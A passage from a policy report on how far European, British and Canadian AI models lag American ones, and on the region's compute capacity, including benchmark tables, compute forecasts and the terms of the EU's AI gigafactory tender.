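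Until the clerk was working again, the treasury would lose €24,000 in tax on the wage and gain €12,500 in tax on the profit, at rates of 40 and 25 per cent respectively. Perhaps for this reason, the blueprint also proposes changes to taxation and the welfare state, as Gaveas (2026) reports in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*.

Defenders of adoption can reply that makers of new technology usually keep very little of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the benefit of their innovations since 1948, and that nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Frontier AI could be an exception, because it has few suppliers and chips are scarce. But where a free open model does a task well, an American company cannot charge much more than it costs to run that model,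 so users are most exposed to high prices on tasks that only the best models can do.

### Dependence and second-best models

The more a country uses foreign AI, the more it would lose if another government withdrew access. Supporters of adoption reply that much of the investment would keep its value if the country changed suppliers. A hospital that has organized its records and trained its staff can switch to a different model, perhaps a weaker one, and keep most of the benefit.

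Changing AI supplier is harder for factory robots, because the model has to work with particular sensors and motors. The whole system also has to pass safety checks, and certification could make the change more expensive. The blueprint acknowledges this danger, and Bracy, in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* (2026), quotes its warning that unless Europe builds its own AI for robots, "its factories will run on models and platforms developed outside of Europe". Training such systems requires data on force, pressure and temperature, which Europe's factory records can supply. Snabe therefore favours adoption where Europe is far behind and production where he thinks it can still lead.

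Firms with second-best models could also lose customers to competitors with better ones. For now, the evidence that training and software increase the gains from AI suggests that most firms would benefit more from using their current models well than from getting slightly better ones. But if a model can rewrite a company's software and redesign its procedures by itself, the slow reorganisation that Ding describes could take months instead of decades. Firms with the best models would then also adopt AI faster, so putting adoption first would be a reason to pay for access to frontier models.

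## Whether the capability gap closes by itself

How much a country loses by using second-best models depends on how far behind those models are and whether the gap is growing. If the American lead were shrinking by itself, governments could wait for cheap models to arrive and would have little reason to pay for a frontier laboratory or bargain for access. The evidence so far is discouraging for Europe. Mistral fell further behind the leaders between 2024 and early 2026, while the best Chinese developers mostly stayed within nine months of them.

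### Lags in months

One simple measure of a follower's capability lag is the time between its model's release and that of the first model to score at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below applies this measure to scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

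| Model | Release | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 months |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
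| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (update) | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Mistral came closest to the leaders in the summer of 2024, when they had improved only a little on GPT-4. That September, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Mistral's scores rose by about 8.5 points a year between Large 2 and Medium 3.5, which was faster than the field had improved before reasoning models but too slow to keep up with the leaders.

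The lag for Medium 3.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for its score runs from 139.7 to 145.3, and at the top of that range the lag would be 12 months. Medium 3.5 is also a mid-sized model, so the comparison is a little unfair to Mistral. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as new results come in, so it is only safe to compare scores from the same date. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, for example, now lists that model at 133, more than two points lower than in September.

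When Mistral released Medium 3.5, the leading model was 19 points ahead on the index. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can usually finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If 5 points still matched a doubling, the leader could handle tasks about 14 times as long as Medium 3.5 could.

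Mistral Large 4 is too new for the table, but it has clearly narrowed the gap somewhat. It scores 26 on the current version of Artificial Analysis' index, while Medium 3.5 scores 5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already replaced with a newer version, scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The firm changes its tests as models improve, which would explain why the preview of Large 4 scored 38 in October and scores 25 now.

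Converting Large 4's score into months would require the scores of older leading models on the same version of the test. But several Chinese open models beat the preview in October, and the best Chinese open models are four to ten months behind the leaders, depending on the test. A reasonable guess is that Large 4 lags by six months to a year.

Cohere is further back. Its Command A+ scores 6 on the current index, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reported that the model was about level with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, when it came out in May 2026. Haiku scores 143.0 on Epoch AI's scale, a score the leaders passed between December 2024 and March 2025. If the two models were level on that scale too, Command A+ was 14 to 17 months behind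 at its release.

The model did come first in one test that matters to banks and ministries. When it did not know an answer, it avoided inventing one 86 per cent of the time. But it answered only 9 per cent of the test's questions correctly.

Few other models from the three regions are close enough to the frontier to measure. Epoch AI's September table includes 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026. American companies made 35 (counting Google DeepMind as American), Chinese companies made 22, and Mistral made one. None came from Canada. The table's latest model from an independent British developer is one Stability AI released in July 2023.

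The AI Index shows a similar pattern among notable models, meaning those considered technically advanced or influential. Its 2025 edition counted 40 from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from all of Europe. The much larger national totals quoted earlier also include small models.

### Why the lag depends on the test

On Epoch AI's index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For open-weight models, Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months. But the average gap in score was 8 points, which would be closer to seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

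These figures may understate the gap, because developers can train their models towards well-known tests. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests. Eight of them are private, so developers cannot train on their questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

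A short lag can also hide a large difference on hard tasks. Kimi K3 was about four months behind on the index when Moonshot launched it. The British and American testing institutes jointly assessed its hacking skills, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. The institutes gave models 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs code from websites in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models were able to use an average of 20 of them to run arbitrary code, but Kimi K3 could not do so with any. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get such results, though a government with special access might.

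People who simply chat with the models see much less of a difference. On Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 in March 2026 and DeepSeek's 1,424, according to Stanford HAI. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

### Catching up and falling behind

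Economists have studied a similar question for whole countries. Moses Abramovitz's *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) starts from the advantage that countries behind the leader have in being able to copy. When such a country replaces an old factory, it can adopt the best existing technology, so the further behind it is, the faster it can grow. Its growth slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

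Abramovitz compared labour productivity in 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979. He found that they converged, but mostly after the Second World War. For decades before that, the United States had pulled further ahead of the rest. Lagging countries could use the leader's technology only if they had what he called social capability, such as an educated population, large firms and working financial institutions. The technology also had to suit their circumstances, and American mass production suited a huge market with cheap raw materials.

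Europe, Britain and Canada have the education to use frontier methods. Their difficulty is more that these methods suit a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips. Among companies with that many chips, knowledge spreads quickly. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. The American laboratories hire each other's staff and can soon afford to repeat whatever a rival has shown to be possible.

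Followers with fewer chips still gain from published research. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in detailed technical reports, so anybody can use those methods. Each year, such methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. DeepSeek-V3, the language model on which DeepSeek built R1, came out 21 months after GPT-4, scored seven points higher and took less than a sixth as many operations to train.

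A quicker way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This saves effort because the weaker model would otherwise need many failed attempts to reach the same solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained one copy of an open 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, and another copy on R1's outputs. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first copy got 47 per cent right and the distilled copy 73 per cent. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still need stronger base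 models and more reinforcement learning.

The leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mistral and Cohere, which sell to banks and governments, could hardly risk doing the same. They can learn from many open Chinese models, whose licences allow it, but those models themselves trail the leading American ones. This may partly explain why Mistral's and Cohere's lags have been longer.

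Open weights let people use capable models without training their own. In August 2026 Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index. That equalled GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, and was one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. A model of Qwen's size can run on a single powerful chip. Alibaba may have tuned Qwen to the tests, but even a lower score would mean that a small firm can now run a model with capabilities that only a large data centre could have offered a year or two ago.

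### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1, and R1 scored only three points lower. The chip time for the final training of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many politicians in Europe had it in mind when they concluded that a clever team no longer needed much money. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been collecting Nvidia chips since before ChatGPT existed.

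DeepSeek's R1 showed that a skilled team with a modest cluster could reproduce an important new method within months, even though OpenAI had kept the details secret. Knowing that reasoning training worked was probably much of what DeepSeek needed. The timing also helped, because the method was new and the leaders had not yet put much compute into it.

After R1, DeepSeek's lag grew from one month to eight by the end of 2025 and nine by April 2026, before falling to six, so R1 did not show that keeping up would stay cheap. R1 also came after o1 and did not surpass it, so it is weak evidence that a follower can take the lead. It is encouraging for Mistral that Large 4 made a similar jump with 3,800 chips, but discouraging that DeepSeek could not hold its position despite having a strong team and open access to the same research.

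### What keeps the leaders ahead

Cheaper training also helps the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where each developer gets a better model from the compute it already has.

Suppose somebody publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient. A company with 4,000 chips can then train a model that used to need 40,000. A company with 400,000 chips can train a model that would have needed four million, more than anyone had been able to use. Old capabilities become widely available, but the company with the most compute will usually be the first to find new ones. Wider access helps a country that mainly wants useful software, but it may do little for one that worries about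 rivals having better models.

The leaders' compute is also growing quickly, and their far larger revenue helps to pay for it. When a leader releases a good model, it attracts customers and uses their payments to buy chips for the next one, while a follower has to persuade investors to pay for its chips in advance.

Leaders also publish less than they did. Google published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI then built its business on it, which showed the whole industry that publishing research can help competitors. Methods still spread through staff who change jobs and rivals who work backwards from the results, but that takes time. If it takes six months and the leaders find something important every six months, followers will remain one important discovery behind.

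AI itself may widen the gap more than any of these, because laboratories use their strongest models in their own research. A follower can rent the public versions, so the leader's advantage comes from the models it has not yet released. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not offer a model of the same class to the general public until June. Two months is a short lead. Researchers also still need chips to test the ideas a model produces, although the leader has more of those too. The advantage would grow if companies kept their best models to themselves for longer, or if the US government again stopped foreigners from using them.

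### Whether extra compute stops mattering

The best theoretical argument that the gap will close is in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT. It rests on the way a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as developers add compute. Researchers usually describe this with a formula of the form

L = E + A / C^α

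where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

If α is 0.15, a plausible value, a leader with 11.4 times the follower's compute will have a removable loss (the part above E) about 31 per cent lower than the follower's. If both then increase their compute a hundredfold, each one's removable loss roughly halves, and so does the difference between them. The leader's removable loss stays 31 per cent lower, but both removable losses shrink towards zero as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models built on small budgets will eventually be almost as good as the best, and find that this can hold even if the leader's compute grows faster than everyone else's.

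One weakness is that a small difference in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without an error in 37 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent, it will do so in only 13 per cent. As customers give models longer tasks, small differences in reliability become more valuable.

The argument also assumes that everybody uses one kind of training on one kind of text and follows the same curve. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the leaders are leaving that curve. OpenAI published data on how well its models predict the company's own code after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about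 seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Under the standard formula, progress should have slowed.

Extra compute on the old curve is therefore unlikely to explain the change, and OpenAI has probably found better methods. These figures come from one company and one type of text, so nobody can be sure how general the improvement is. The methods could also spread to other developers in time, as reasoning training did. But the "meek models" argument holds only if they spread faster than OpenAI finds the next improvement, and OpenAI has said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

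### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these forces combine. Suppose a follower has 1/11.4 of the leader's compute, a ratio drawn from the estimates of computing capacity in the next section. Each year its compute grows by a factor k, and better methods let it get the same result from 1/a of the compute. After t years its effective compute has grown by a factor of (a × k)^t. It reaches the leader's present level when that factor equals 11.4, so

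t = ln(11.4) / (ln a + ln k)

If a is 3 and k is 2.26, the follower needs about 1.3 years. If a is 1, meaning that the follower gets no better methods, it needs about 3.0 years. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that effective compute is the same as capability and that the follower can use all its scattered chips as one.

A value of 3 for a is in line with the available estimates. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, halving about every eight months, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 for the yearly factor. The comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also gives 2.8 a year, which is somewhat too low because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

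Some followers have done much better than that. In May 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Anthropic's three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet using an estimated one-eighth of the compute. General methods don't improve that fast, so DeepSeek must have gained in other ways, perhaps by tuning the model to the tests or training it on stronger models' outputs. For a follower that imitates this well, *a* might be 10, and *t* would fall to about nine months.

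Meanwhile, the leader keeps advancing. If its methods and compute grow at the same rates as the follower's, it will still have 11.4 times as much compute when the follower reaches the leader's earlier level, and the lag will stay at 1.3 years. If the leader's compute triples each year while the follower's grows 2.26-fold, the ratio rises to about 27 after three years and the lag to 1.7 years. Secrecy could have almost the same effect. If compute grew at the same rate for both but the leader's methods improved fourfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the leader's combined advantage in compute and methods would also reach about 27-fold in three years.

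The gap closes only if a × k is larger for the follower than for the leader. Better methods that reach everyone help both sides equally, so they shorten the lag without reducing the leader's compute advantage. If the leader's compute tripled every year, a follower with equally good methods would have to multiply its own compute by 4.9 every year to catch up within five years, or by about 2,800 over the period.

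## How much computing capacity exists and is being built

The 11.4-to-1 compute ratio in the last example comes from *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the American think tank RAND. It counts AI chips of different types in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. At the start of 2026 Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and the United States had roughly 1.4 million. With all confirmed and likely projects included, Europe would have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

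Europe's stock would thus rise from 9 per cent of America's to about 16 per cent, while the absolute gap would grow from about 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 16 million. The ratio matters more for the capability lag. If the leader has six times the follower's compute instead of 11.4 times, the formula in the last section gives a lag of about 11 months, down from 1.3 years, provided the follower can use all its chips as a single system. The absolute gap matters more for inference, because it shows how many more users and AI agents American data centres could serve.

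Under these forecasts, Europe's computing capacity would grow by an average factor of 2.26 a year over four years, and America's by 1.93. If both rates continued, Europe would catch up in about 2041.

The other main estimate, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, is less encouraging. Published with the scenario, it measures compute by the electrical power of AI data centres. It puts Europe's share of the world total at roughly 5 per cent today, 8 per cent in 2028 and slightly above 5 per cent in 2031. It projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026, with each gigawatt about the output of a large nuclear reactor, to around 370 GW in 2031.

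### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference could come from the units. A newer chip does more calculations per watt, so a region with old or inefficient chips has a larger share of world compute in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents. China has about 11.5 per cent of world compute by electrical power and around 5 per cent by processing power. But Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so the choice of unit hardly changes the comparison between them.

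How much capacity each estimate includes matters far more. EuroHPC expects a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to need 150 megawatts (MW). At that rate, RAND's 123,000 would need less than 0.2 gigawatts (GW), while 5 per cent of 30 GW is 1.5 GW, so the two figures can't both cover every AI chip in Europe. RAND's probably covers mainly large clusters whose size is publicly known. These matter most for training a frontier model, but the figure leaves out a lot of capacity for running models.

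The forecasts differ even more. RAND forecasts 3.2 million H100-equivalents in Europe, which would need about 5 GW, and 19.4 million in the United States, which would need about 29 GW. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW in Europe and about 255 GW in the United States, for a year later than RAND's forecast. Its European figure is about four times RAND's, but Europe's share is still smaller because the paper's American figure is about nine times RAND's.

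The estimates differ because Andersson Lipcsey and Negele add up projects, while Europe 2031 does that only for Europe, using a database of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. Europe 2031 takes its world total from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and checks it against the number of chips that ASML's machines could print. Its figure for the United States is what remains after subtracting Europe, China and everywhere else.

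Counting announced projects gives too low a figure for 2030, because a company can still announce a site in 2027 and open it by then. Working from chip supply can give too high a figure, because buyers may be unable to pay for all the chips or find power for them. Combining the two methods understates Europe's share, because any European data centre not yet announced is in effect counted as American. The fall from 8 per cent in 2028 to about 5 per cent in 2031 may therefore be partly an artefact. However, the combined estimate also rests on the assumption that developers will build most of what they have announced, which favours Europe.

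*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which also counts individual facilities, projects a much smaller world total of 48.5 GW by 2030. It gives the United States 35.3 GW, fairly close to RAND's figure, and ranks the UK third with 1.4 GW. France would therefore have less than 1.4 GW, but Europe 2031's shares imply nearly 8 GW there a year later. The estimates differ this much even though the two studies use many of the same announcements.

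A few large projects account for much of this uncertainty. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) shows 101 known European projects from the Europe 2031 data, and the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* put Europe at about 17.5 GW in 2031, a share slightly below 5 per cent. The later version puts it at 21 GW, and France accounts for the whole increase, with its share of the European total rising from 24 to 37 per cent. If a couple of French projects fell through, the forecast would return to about 17.5 GW.

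"Europe" in this forecast also includes Norway and the UK. Norway has 9 per cent of the European capacity expected in 2031, and the UK has at least one site of more than 500 MW. The EU alone would have about 5 per cent of world compute, or slightly less. The database counts data centres by location, regardless of who owns them.

### The EU's AI factories

The EU's public capacity consists mainly of 19 AI factories, which are support centres attached to supercomputers. According to Sieker (2025), each has up to 25,000 H100-equivalents and serves small and medium-sized companies, researchers and start-ups. These users usually pay nothing. The Commission has put EU and national spending on the programme and its supercomputers at about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027.

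Very few of the 19 are near that upper limit. JUPITER, the most powerful, has about 24,000 chips, a fifth of RAND's total for Europe. It ranks fifth in the world on the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking overstates Europe's position in AI, because the list measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation and includes only machines whose owners submit results, which most AI companies don't. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

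AI factories suit start-ups that want to adapt an existing model and laboratories that want to test a new method. They have to serve many such users at once, so no single user can use a whole machine for months to train one large model.

### Seven gigafactories

The gigafactories are supposed to fill that gap. The EU first planned five, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and now wants up to seven. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into two sizes and two phases.

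| | Medium-scale sites | Large-scale sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |

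At these minimums, the seven sites would open with 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 600,000, nearly five times RAND's count for the whole of Europe at the start of 2026. Bidders may exceed the minimums, but they won't get extra EU funding for doing so.

The programme's headline figure is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €2 billion of this, all public money, is reasonably certain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which member states must at least match. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments are still negotiating. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to put in €20 billion.

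The consortium that wins a EuroHPC contract has to finance construction of the site, and the EU and member states promise to buy computing time there for five years once it opens. This protects taxpayers if a site is never finished. Private investors carry nearly all the early risk, although the public contract secures part of their income.

The EU's contribution also can't exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, which could leave some of the EU's money unspent. To collect the full €1 billion, a large site would need to spend almost €6 billion on equipment alone, while EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion.

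The public share of the computing time is for researchers, public authorities, start-ups and other companies. About half of it will come as tools for training and adapting models, and the rest as finished models and services for offices without AI specialists. Operators can sell the capacity outside the public share to anyone who passes a security screening. If a public project needs to train a very large model, operators must make their best efforts to give it one undivided block of chips.

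That last provision matters most to anyone who wants a European frontier model. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses to define a frontier model. With a third of the site, a public project would need about three months. One gigafactory is therefore enough to train a frontier model by California's current definition, but that definition will be well out of date by the time the sites are finished.

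### Deadlines and bids

The call opened on 30 July 2026 and was due to close on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium-scale sites until 4 February 2027 because some member states needed more time to approve their share of the funding. At the end of November, bidders for the large sites got until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

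Nobody yet knows how many bids there will be. The absence of bids in October means little, since companies often submit complicated tenders in the last few days. In November, EuroHPC changed its submission links and told bidders that it would disregard everything already in the system, including completed tenders. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives technical reasons for this. An informal call for interest in 2025 drew 76 responses, none of them binding.

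Some groups have announced that they will compete. Nokia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, the telecoms company Telia and the energy-storage maker Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). At least one site would have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself, because EuroHPC doesn't accept a collection of small sites. The Spanish and Catalan governments are bidding for a large site with Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

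The delays annoy companies that have already started. České Radiokomunikace is building the largest Czech data centre, near Prague, and would like to expand it into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. Two customers had already agreed to take tens of megawatts between them.

The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, though the February deadline for medium-scale sites leaves little time to do so. Operators then have up to 18 months to open, so a consortium that signed in mid-2027 could start as late as the end of 2028. It would have up to another year to expand once the EU released the money. Most of the 600,000 chips are unlikely to be running before 2029.

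### A gigafactory next to the largest American sites

Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry* ranked the five gigafactories of the original plan 34th to 38th among the world's planned data centres. The largest cluster then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s, twice as many as a large gigafactory must eventually have.

American companies have since moved on to much bigger sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five American data centres to pass one gigawatt during 2026, including one that Amazon was building for Anthropic in Indiana and xAI's second site in Memphis. Construction schedules slip, so the forecast is only a rough guide to the size of the largest site today. At EuroHPC's rate of 150 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents, one gigawatt would power about 670,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps a million with newer chips.

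On that basis, one large gigafactory at its minimum size would have between a tenth and a seventh of the compute of one American gigawatt site. All seven together would have slightly less compute than one such site. They would reach that level about three years later, and the compute would be divided among at least seven countries.

The comparison is too harsh if gigafactories are meant to serve European industry, because a manufacturer can train a model on its own factory data with a few hundred chips. It is fair if they are meant to train models that compete with the best, which is how the Commission has often presented the programme. Privately financed sites could come closer. Silicon Continent lists a French project with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which would have ranked 11th in the world among those planned at the time.

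### Britain's public machines and growth zones

Researchers and companies can apply for time on Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI machine, and smaller firms can use it for free. In 2025 the government set a target to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Starting from Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, that would mean about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or one large gigafactory.

The funding looks too small for that target. The government announced £1 billion for the expansion in June 2025. That would buy roughly 23,000 H100-equivalents at the cost EuroHPC expects for a gigafactory, about €50,000 per chip including the building. The £750 million national supercomputer might add 17,000 if its budget is separate. The same processing power gets cheaper every year, so buying late would help. But the price would have to fall by more than half to reach the target with both sums, and spending most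 of the money near 2030 would leave British researchers short of computing capacity until then.

For larger sites, Britain relies on private money. It has designated AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first was Culham in Oxfordshire, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Each is meant to have at least 500 MW eventually, so five zones would provide at least 2.5 GW. The government has said Britain will need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* cautiously estimates that Britain will have 1.4 GW that year, which is less than a quarter of the stated need but still the third-highest total in the world.

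Stargate UK is the best-known example of how uncertain such projects are. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced it in September 2025 and planned to install up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, blaming energy costs and regulation, and said it would go ahead when conditions were right. Britain had offered a site and political support, but OpenAI could put its chips elsewhere.

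### Canada's compute strategy

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, provides C$2 billion over five years. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, used mainly by researchers. Another C$700 million is to help companies build data centres, and C$300 million subsidises computing time for small and medium-sized firms. The 2025 budget assigned C$926 million to a large public AI facility, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already set aside.

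At EuroHPC's expected cost per chip, C$1 billion would buy about 12,000 H100-equivalents, or half of JUPITER's capacity. That would considerably help university researchers in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton, who for years had far fewer chips than their former students at American companies, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model. The C$1.7 billion that Cohere must commit to Canadian infrastructure by 2030 is larger than the whole public supercomputing budget.

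Cohere was also the first company to receive data centre funding under Canada's sovereign computing strategy, up to C$240 million. It chose an American company, CoreWeave, to run the site, so the strategy's first data centre funding went to capacity that a foreign company would manage. Cohere could still get the chips it needed nearby and soon.

Canada's private plans are far bigger. Europe 2031 lists two announced sites of 2.4 and 1.2 GW, which together would have about a sixth of the capacity it expects in all of Europe. Relative to the size of its economy, Canada would then have nearly twice as much AI compute as Europe. Bell plans another 500 MW in British Columbia, and the investor Kevin O'Leary has proposed a 7.5 GW site in Alberta. However, announcing a data centre costs very little, and Europe 2031 considers multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe more likely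 to fail than those inside.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

These totals show where chips are or will be. Whether a country can use the chips in a dispute depends on who owns and runs them, and which government can give those people orders.

Europe has the clearest control over JUPITER, which European public bodies own and German staff operate. Washington could withhold spare parts and future chips but could not switch the machine off. A host government has the least control over a data centre that an American cloud company owns and fills with its own chips. It could in theory take over the building, but it would still need people who can run the system, and it would be starting a much larger dispute. Many sites fall between these two cases. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that European operators often lease new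 data centres to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because a long contract with one of them pays back the investment faster. The American tenant then decides what happens inside the European-owned building.

The gigafactory rules address part of this problem. An entity controlled by EU member states or their nationals must lead each project, and EuroHPC's definition of control covers vetoes and financial links as well as majority ownership. Operating data must stay in the EU, and the staff who run the critical systems must work there. But large customers, expressly including the big American cloud companies, may run their share of the chips outside most of these conditions.

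Open Future sees a contradiction in allowing American tenants, since the companies most able to fill a gigafactory are those whose dominance it is meant to reduce. The objection is strong, but EuroHPC has kept some control by requiring operators to screen final users throughout the site, including American tenants' users, and to broaden their customer base over time. Banning American tenants might also leave the sites half empty. Sieker, too, doubts that European demand will be large enough to fill them.

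The chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get them. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European-designed chips in the second phase but doesn't require it.

Foreign-owned capacity may give a government some bargaining power. The Future Society's *European AI compute* suggests that it might be enough for negotiating access to frontier models, even if highly sensitive data needs much more European control. Leicht expects companies to lobby against cutting off a country that hosts their data centres, but they would have less reason to do so for a country with 2 per cent of their capacity than for one with 20 per cent. The Future Society also warns that foreign developers, or the governments that license them, may refuse to put their best models in European data centres whose security is too weak. Data centres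 built to secure access to frontier models would then have only older ones.

### The 15 per cent target

Snabe's blueprint puts Europe's share of world AI compute at 15 per cent in 2030, and Europe 2031's optimistic epilogue gives the same share for 2031. For comparison, Europe has about a quarter of the world's GDP.

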